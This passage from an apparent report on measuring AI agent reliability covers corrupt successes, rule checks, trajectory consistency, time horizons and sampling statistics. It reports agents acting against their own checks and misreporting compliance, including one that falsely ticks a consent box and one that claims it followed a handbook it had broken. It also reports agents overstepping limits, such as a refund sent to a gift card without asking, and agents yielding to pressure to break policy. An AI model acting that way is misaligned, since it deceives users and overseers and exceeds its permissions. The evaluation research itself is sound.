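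In one case, about a patient who wanted a mobility scooter, sixteen runs achieved all the required results, but in every one the agent made a false statement on a consent form. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to withdraw it, but it had never asked the patient. The models may share a tendency to miss this requirement, or it may be easy for anyone to miss. A program confirmed that the case can be completed within the rules, but no human advocate attempted the simulated cases, so there is no human rate for comparison.

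Rule checks have two other weaknesses. First, they cover only rules that someone has turned into code, and Vasudevan and colleagues left out 134 rules of conduct that require judgement. Second, the agents write their requests in ordinary language, and another model translates these into actions the program can check. A mistranslation could create a breach or hide one, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened in the scored runs.

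A rule can also be too shallow if it only tests whether the agent ran a required check. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow a long set of standing instructions, agents often ran the check and then acted against its result, and such a rule would pass those runs. A company cannot rely on the agent's own account either, since nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often with citations of the sections it had broken.

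### Log review by people and models

Someone who reads the whole log can notice faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the review is for, since a search for rare disasters must avoid misses, while an estimate of how common a behaviour is must also avoid false alarms. Reviewers should then confirm that the logs contain everything they need, write precise criteria, and compare a model's labels with human ones on logs not used to develop the criteria. Finally, they should count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, because a shortcut that agents try mainly in runs that fail anyway does little to inflate the score.

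The researchers applied this method to 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, had language models search the logs of failed runs for faults in the test, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors.

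Removing these tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% (10.4 of 50 tasks) to 40.0% (10 of 25), so the agents had almost never solved the removed tasks in all five runs. The review covered only failed runs, so it could reveal faults that lowered scores but not faults that let bad runs pass. The corrected score may therefore still be too high.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

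The model judges made many mistakes. GPT-5 missed two of the 25 tasks that the researchers had identified as faulty and wrongly flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one and wrongly flagged nine. Human judgement is not a perfect standard either, because Amazon researchers who had reviewed the tasks earlier disagreed with these researchers on nine of the 50.

A simple text search of the logs is sometimes enough to reveal faulty means. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of agents. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers of these runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents. If such an answer happened to be right, a test that checked only answers would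 count it as a success for the agents.

### Corrupt success

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state but breaks the required procedure. They ran three models four times each on every retail and airline task in τ-bench. They then used GPT-5 to check whether the agent in each run followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A run that reached the correct final state no longer counted as a success if it failed any of these checks.

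| Model and tasks | Success rate | Success rate without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

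Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral's model ranked above Kimi by ordinary success rate but below it when violations counted against them. All three models are well behind the best current ones, but results from BABA-Bench suggest that newer models still have this problem.

Some of the violations were serious. In one successful run, the final booking was exactly what the test expected, but Kimi had told the customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the airline's records gave 11 p.m. The customer was changing to a cheaper flight and wanted the refund on a certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, Kimi sent the refund to a gift card without asking.

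GPT-5's violations seem to vary more between runs than the permission breaches in BABA-Bench. It solved 58% of the shop tasks in all four runs (its pass^4), and about 73% of its successes involved no violations. If the violations always occurred on the same tasks, its pass^4 without violations would be around 43%, and if they occurred at random, it would be around 17%. The actual figure is 24%, so checking the procedure in several runs would catch many violations that checking a single run would miss. However, some of this variation may come from the judge.

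People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen verdicts by the judge, and about 95% of the 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks. These checks seem to cover only violations that the judge had reported, so they provide little evidence of how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and if it tends to miss its own mistakes, its lead over the other two models is overstated.

The share of corrupt successes also depends on what counts as a violation. Cao and colleagues give every violation the same weight, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. For example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

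### When an unusual route is legitimate

A common objection to process checks is that many tasks can be done in several ways, so a test that penalises an unusual method measures conformity rather than reliability. The calculator example supports this objection. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a version of it, which holds that an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of capability and that test designers should not dictate methods. They reply that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the surroundings.

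A method is faulty if it would fail or cause harm in other cases that the agent is likely to meet. Approving refunds without reading the policy is faulty because some customers will request them after the deadline. Mental arithmetic may or may not be faulty, and the best way to find out is to give the agent harder sums. Looking up an answer online is often what an employee should do. In a test of research skills, however, it makes the score a poor guide to how the agent would do on questions that nobody has answered yet.

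Some rules matter even when breaking them doesn't change the result. An agent that shares a patient's medical records without consent wrongs the patient, whether or not the scooter arrives. Consent is part of such a task, so a run without it has failed. The objection is therefore strongest against tests that compare an agent's steps with a single model answer, and much weaker against tests like BABA-Bench that accept any permitted route.

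### Trajectory consistency

Trajectory consistency is how closely repeated runs of a task follow the same steps. Rabanser and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. For each measure, they average the differences over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1, so identical runs score 1 on both.

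Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and issues the refund in one run, but in the next it reads the policy, looks up the order and then issues the refund. The actions are the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires changing two of the three positions, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If the agent instead looked up the order, issued the refund and then read the policy, the score for order would also be 0.33. Because a harmless change of order can get the same score as a serious one, the measure cannot replace rules about which steps must come first.

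In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, 12 agents that answered research questions score 0.66 to 0.83 for consistency in the types of action they take and 0.49 to 0.73 for consistency in the order. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the five most consistent agents score 0.84 to 0.88 for types and 0.73 to 0.79 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this gap a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of unstable planning. But any difference in the mix of actions is also a difference in the sequence, so under their definitions the score for types can never be lower than the score for order, and only the size of the gap is informative.

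An agent can vary its route and still be accurate. On GAIA, the agent with the lowest score for consistency of order, 0.49, was the most accurate of the 12, with 74.7% of answers correct. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall reliability score for brainstorming and other open-ended work.

Taking consistent steps matters more when someone has to inspect or undo an agent's work. An auditor at a bank can't read every trajectory. If an agent nearly always takes the same steps, a small sample gives the auditor a good idea of the rest, including any check the agent always skips. If the steps vary, the auditor has to read many more trajectories or have a program check the rules in every run.

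## How errors build up over long tasks

The lamp refund takes an agent only a few steps. The shop might also ask an agent to move ten years of order records into new software, which would take an engineer a week. An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still fail most tasks of that size, because every step is another chance to go wrong. How fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on whether errors become more or less likely as the work goes on, and on whether the agent notices and repairs them.

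### Constant hazard and half-lives

In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with the same probability q and fails the task if it gets any step wrong. It completes a task of n steps with probability qⁿ. If q is 99%, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks.

The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. Steps vary in size, so researchers often measure the stretch by the time a person would need for it. If the hazard rate is constant at λ per hour, the probability of completing a task of t hours is

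S(t) = e^(−λt)

An agent's success rate halves with every additional ln 2/λ hours of task length. This interval is the agent's half-life, h, and the formula can also be written as S(t) = 0.5^(t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks will complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which its predicted success rate equals a stated value, and under a constant hazard rate the horizon for a success rate p is

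h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about one seventh, the 99% horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do 13-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

When Ord wrote, the 50% horizon of the best agents was doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If the doubling time were four months, the delay would be about two years.

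Ord compared the model with published results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as a more complicated curve. A good fit would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. It would also mean that an agent that has worked correctly for thirty hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started.

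### METR's time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe its method. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had too few usable attempts, so it relied on an expert's value instead. Agents then attempt the same tasks, a program scores each run, and METR fits a curve to the results:

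S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A ten-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, regardless of how long the agent itself takes.

An agent with a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks may always solve the same half of them, or it may have an even chance of solving each one every time it tries. METR's agents are closer to the first kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an agent attempted one of these tasks several times, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

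The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily on either side of that range. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

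The human times could be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and calculates that every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people's times typically differ. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

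METR (2026) also notes that, compared with ordinary work, its tasks are well defined, need little knowledge of a particular company or codebase, and are less messy. The shop's data migration would probably be harder than a METR task of the same length, because nobody has written down what half the old database fields mean.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks, that many of the human times for those tasks were guesses, and that the newest models were already solving nearly all the tasks in the test.

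In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The success rate at that length is presumably 50%. If the week is 40 hours and the risk of failure is the same in every hour, the models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 13 hours. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% lengths were the same as in METR's February estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% length would be about 3 hours.

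According to the update's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Progress was weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Horizons measured on a company's own work can be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's results to September 2026, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizon was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the longer figure is extrapolated from a general index of model ability.

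Naam considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This would greatly affect the 80% horizon. If an agent has a constant hazard rate on possible tasks but 15% of tasks are impossible, its success rate cannot exceed 85%, and its 80% horizon is one eleventh of its half-life instead of one third. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

### Declining hazard and mixed difficulty

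Later analysts replaced the constant hazard rate with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that fail mostly when new:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the scale. When κ is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rate falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in 2026, on similar evidence, that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard rates fall as a task goes on.

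The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot elsewhere. The table shows three agents with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

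Compared with a constant hazard rate, a declining one raises success rates on very long tasks but shortens the high-reliability horizons. If the Weibull fits are right, Ord's estimate that the 99% horizon is one seventieth of the 50% horizon would therefore be too optimistic.

These fits describe how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a particular task. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 1% chance of a fatal error each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 30% chance. The average success rate would be 84.5% on one-hour tasks, 56.0% on five-hour tasks and 46.6% on ten-hour tasks.

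Most attempts at the hard tasks have failed by the later hours, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from easy ones. If all the tasks are assumed to be alike, the hourly risk of failure therefore appears to fall from 15.5% at the start to about 5% in the sixth hour and under 2% in the eleventh. The same effect could explain why success falls more slowly with task length for people than for agents, since, as Ord noted, METR's human results combine people of different ability.

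Zhao proved that when β is 1 or less in METR's formula, the curve alone can't rule out constant hazard rates, because some mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard rate, produces exactly the same curve. In those cases, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhao also considered tasks whose hazard rates rise or fall in the Weibull pattern. Each task's own κ, which Zhao calls k, can take any value at or above the fitted κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard rate, but the fitted κ was 0.53.

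### What repeated runs and checkpoints can identify

Repeated runs help because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the probability that two runs of a five-hour task both succeed is 0.99¹⁰ for an easy task and 0.7¹⁰ for a hard one. These are also the probabilities that one run of a ten-hour task succeeds, so the average is 46.6% in both cases. With a constant hazard rate, two runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long is to succeed, whatever the mixture of difficulties.

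More generally, Zhao showed that the chance of two runs of length t both succeeding equals the chance of one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeding. If the hazard rate rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one run of double the length, because neither reaches the later part where failure is more likely, and if the hazard rate falls, they are riskier. Anyone with at least two runs per task can therefore estimate k by comparing the pass^2 curve with the single-run success curve.

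For METR's data, this comparison reverses the earlier conclusion. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that the task length at which agents succeed in all four runs half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter. The actual ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rate rises. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that corrected for mixed difficulty by another method and also found values of k above 1.

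But this calculation compares different tasks, so it assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the results will look as if the hazard rate rises during the task. Running the same tasks more times can't distinguish these two possibilities, because each task has only one length.

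To separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of accumulated errors, researchers can give an agent a short and a long version of the same task and compare its accuracy on the steps that both versions share. Zhao did this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps, before the extra steps could have added any errors.

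The longer versions also had longer lists in the prompt, and the longer lists accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models. With the lists held constant, asking for more steps had little effect on one model and a clearer effect on the other. The tasks were artificial, so these results may not hold for METR's tasks. Even so, k may be 1.6 partly because long tasks are harder throughout, rather than because agents get worse as they work.

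### Testing the claim that errors accelerate

Two studies report that agents' errors accelerate. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) concluded that success falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They ran each model on each task three times with each of two scaffolds, one of which included a notepad for the agent's memory, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

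The main evidence is two comparisons of predicted and actual success rates. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so if long tasks have four times as many steps, it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it solved 22%. If medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones, Mistral Nemo should have solved 29% of them, but it solved 12%. The table applies the same assumptions to all ten models in the simpler scaffold and averages the predictions. The last row extends the pattern to eight times as many steps.

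| Time a person needs | Average success | Predicted from short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | – |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 46% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 29% |

Average success was slightly below the prediction on medium tasks but above it on longer ones, and it was no lower on the longest tasks than on the long ones. Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than predicted. The averages therefore contradict the claim of acceleration.

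How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, average scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Errors may not explain all of the drop in software, because the researchers stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text.

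Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed acceleration to positively correlated errors, meaning that one mistake makes others more likely. But such correlation makes complete success more common. If each of ten steps fails 10% of the time independently, the agent gets all ten right in 35% of runs. If the failures always occur together, that rises to 90%, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

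They also found that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest ones before completing the first part of the task. This suggests that the longest tasks were harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments.

The paper also describes sudden "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models in the study, had them in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. However, the program that detects meltdowns measures the variety in the agent's last five tool calls, and the published threshold amounts to four or more different tools. It could easily flag an agent that was working normally, and it would miss one that was stuck repeating a single call.

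*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task in which a program can check every step, producing 10,664 trajectories. The agent had to keep account balances, follow the changing value of a variable, edit a string of text, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant error rate per step fitted the results better than the two alternatives Mittal tried, a sudden drop and a straight-line decline.

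Mittal concludes that errors accelerate within a run, because average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But when an account balance is wrong, the balances calculated from it will usually be wrong too, so step accuracy falls even if the chance of a new error stays constant. If that chance were constant and the same in every run, and agents never repaired errors, accuracy would fall from 58% in the first third to about 5% in the last. The actual fall was much smaller, probably because the runs included both easy and hard tasks or because agents repaired some errors.

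A better test would take only the runs that are still fully correct at each step and measure what fraction go wrong at the next one. Differences in difficulty between tasks would make this rate fall over time, because runs on hard tasks would drop out first. A rise would therefore be good evidence that errors become more likely as a task goes on.

The chain task gives stronger evidence against a constant error rate, at least for some models.

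| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had a constant error rate per link, its 87% success with 8 links would imply about 75% with 16, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. As with METR's tasks, the longer chains may have been harder from the first link. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 7% to 33% as the chains got longer, which no model of accumulating errors predicts.

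Mittal also projects success on longer tasks from an average step reliability of 61%, and gives 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. These figures don't follow from that average, since 0.61⁸ is about 2%. They may be averages of separate projections for each model, in which case the strongest models account for nearly all the success at a hundred steps.

In one experiment, Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text the agent has to read. With the full history available, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36%. With a shortened history, each doubling cut them by 50%, so long texts don't seem to be the main problem. However, shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which it may have needed. In Zhao's experiments, longer lists in the prompt lowered accuracy, which suggests that the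 amount of text matters too.

All the models in these two studies are well behind the best current ones. The errors in the analysis would matter just as much with newer models, but the success rates would probably be different.

### Detecting and repairing errors

Agents can often correct their mistakes, but the compounding argument assumes that every error is fatal. A coding agent, for example, may fix a bug it introduced after a test fails. If an agent makes an error in 2% of steps and every error is fatal, it completes 13% of 100-step tasks. If it immediately repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps contain a fatal error and it completes 82%. Its half-life grows from 34 steps to 346. Taking a vote among several attempts at each step can also reduce the fatal error rate.

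Success still falls exponentially in this case, because each error has only one chance of repair. The pattern changes if the agent can come back to an old error later. Suppose that it still makes an error in 2% of steps, but whenever its work contains an error, it has a 20% chance at each step of finding and repairing it. The work then goes back and forth between correct and incorrect, and after a few dozen steps it is correct about 91% of the time:

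0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.91

This figure is the same for 100 steps and for 1,000, so the agent's success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer, even though it makes as many errors as before. Tasks with good automatic tests probably come closest to this case, which may be one reason agents can complete some very long programming tasks.

Some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong customer or a deleted database with no backup. If one error in twenty is permanent, the agent's success rate becomes 83% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Over a long enough task, these rare errors matter more than the common ones the agent repairs.

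There is little evidence on how often agents recover from errors. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after their first error, but little in those tasks helped them notice one. In 21% of the runs, the agent at some point wrote output that the software could not read as a valid action. A scaffold can detect such a failure immediately and ask the agent to try again, but a wrong balance that looks plausible is much harder to detect.

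DeepSeek V3 completes 92.9% of short tasks but only 79.8% of the longest ones. Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each, which they calculate would raise its success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%. But the agent has to complete all the parts. If a task had four parts, each with a 92.9% chance of success, the agent would complete the whole task 74% of the time, less often than if the task weren't divided.

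Dividing the task helps if something checks each part before the next begins. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each part would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole task 98%. Retries are rarely independent, though. In METR's data, most agents that failed a task once failed it every time, and an agent that misunderstands an old database field will probably misunderstand it again.

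## How many tasks, variants and runs a claim of reliability needs

Suppose the shop can pay for 1,000 test runs of its refund agent. It could run 100 requests ten times each, 1,000 requests once each, or fewer requests under several wordings and date formats. The best choice depends on what the reliability figure should describe and on whether the agent's results vary most across tasks, conditions or runs.

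### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

If the engineers take 100 old requests from the shop's records and the agent succeeds on 70, the 70% can estimate two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could equally well have been in it. The shop needs generalised accuracy, because next month's customers will send new requests. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the tasks are fixed, as when engineers check that an update hasn't broken anything on a standard list.

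The estimate is 70% either way, but its standard error differs. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over many repeats of the whole test. For benchmark accuracy, each repeat would use the same questions, so the standard error includes only the variation between runs. It is different for generalised accuracy because each repeat would use new questions, which adds variation from drawing easier or harder ones.

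Evaluators often estimate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, this is valid for generalised accuracy (on new questions) but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy (on the fixed test), because it treats differences between questions as noise even though the questions never change. The reverse mistake, quoting the narrower range for a fixed test as if it covered new questions, is worse because it claims more than the test can support.

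Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, the probability p that a language model answers a question correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

where a is the language model's general ability and b is the easiness of the question. The values of b follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the software estimates how wide that curve is. If a is 1.4, the language model gets an average question right 80% of the time, a hard one with b = −2 about 35% of the time, and an easy one with b = 2 about 97% of the time. Because the questions are treated as a sample from a population, the result applies beyond the test. Defence analysts use the same method for a similar reason. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that it can allow for a system's good and bad days,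 so that results from a few days of testing still say something about other days.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three sets of questions: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). For generalised accuracy, the mixed model gave about the same estimates as a plain average but with narrower ranges. The ranges are narrower because the mixed model makes more assumptions, such as the bell curve, which may be wrong. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a ranking on the test might not hold for similar questions.

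The method also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which an average score does not. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, where the models tended to get the same question consistently right or wrong, and more between attempts at the same question on the argument task. These tests covered question answering rather than agents with tools, but the statistics also apply to agents.

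### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the standard error of an agent's average success rate over a wider population of tasks:

standard error² = (between-task variance + run variance ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

The between-task variance measures how much the true success rate p differs from task to task. The run variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is zero for an agent that always gets the same result on a given task. For pass-or-fail results, the two add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate across tasks.

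In this example, the refund agent has a mean success rate of 0.7, a between-task variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.09. The two variances add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For a fixed set of tasks, the between-task variance drops out of the formula. The table gives both standard errors in percentage points.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for the wider population |
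|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 100 tasks, ten times each | 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 500 tasks, twice each | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Running the same 100 tasks ten times takes ten times as many runs as running them once, but lowers the standard error for the population by only one percentage point. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.5 points, because the engineers would know the agent's exact success rate on those 100 tasks but would not have tested it on any others. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the shop could report a success rate between 63% and 77% after running 100 tasks ten times, or between 67% and 73% after running 1,000 tasks once.

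A common mistake is to count 1,000 runs of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure for the population was 7.3.

In real agents, the balance between the two variances differs greatly. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks, in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six never. Almost all the variance is between tasks, so running each task five times instead of once lowers the standard error for the population of tasks only from about 4.7 points to 4.6.

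*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a similar example with a much weaker coding agent, which succeeded in about 19.5% of runs. In eight runs of each of 128 tasks, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. For one session of four runs per task, the paper estimates that the success rate on these tasks has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. The usual formula, which treats the 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points. That is too high for these fixed tasks and too low for the wider population of tasks, for which the paper's figures imply about 3 points.

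New tasks are not free, however. Someone has to write each one and check its correct answer. If a new task costs $30 and a run costs $0.60, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each task about six times:

runs per task = √(cost of a task ÷ cost of a run × run variance ÷ between-task variance)

For about $3,360, the shop could run 100 tasks six times each, with a standard error of 3.7 points, or 110 tasks once each, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If it already has thousands of old requests with known answers, adding a task costs almost nothing, and running each one once gives the most precise average.

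### Conditions and generalizability theory

The shop's figure should also hold when customers use other words or the database returns dates in another format. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, splits the variation in scores into parts with different causes. An agent's results vary between tasks, conditions and runs. There is also an interaction between tasks and conditions, because a numeric date, for example, causes trouble only in requests where the date matters. If engineers test every task under every condition, the formula becomes

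standard error² = task ÷ T + condition ÷ C + interaction ÷ (T × C) + run ÷ (T × C × R)

where T is the number of tasks, C the number of conditions and R the number of runs of each combination.

Suppose the variances are 0.12 for tasks, 0.002 for conditions, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.058 for runs. The one for conditions looks negligible, but it means that the agent's average typically moves by 4.5 points from one condition to another. These designs all use 1,000 runs:

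| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one condition, ten runs each | 6.0 |
| 1,000 tasks, one condition, one run each | 4.7 |
| 100 tasks, each under ten conditions, one run each | 3.9 |
| 1,000 tasks, divided among ten conditions, one run each | 2.0 |

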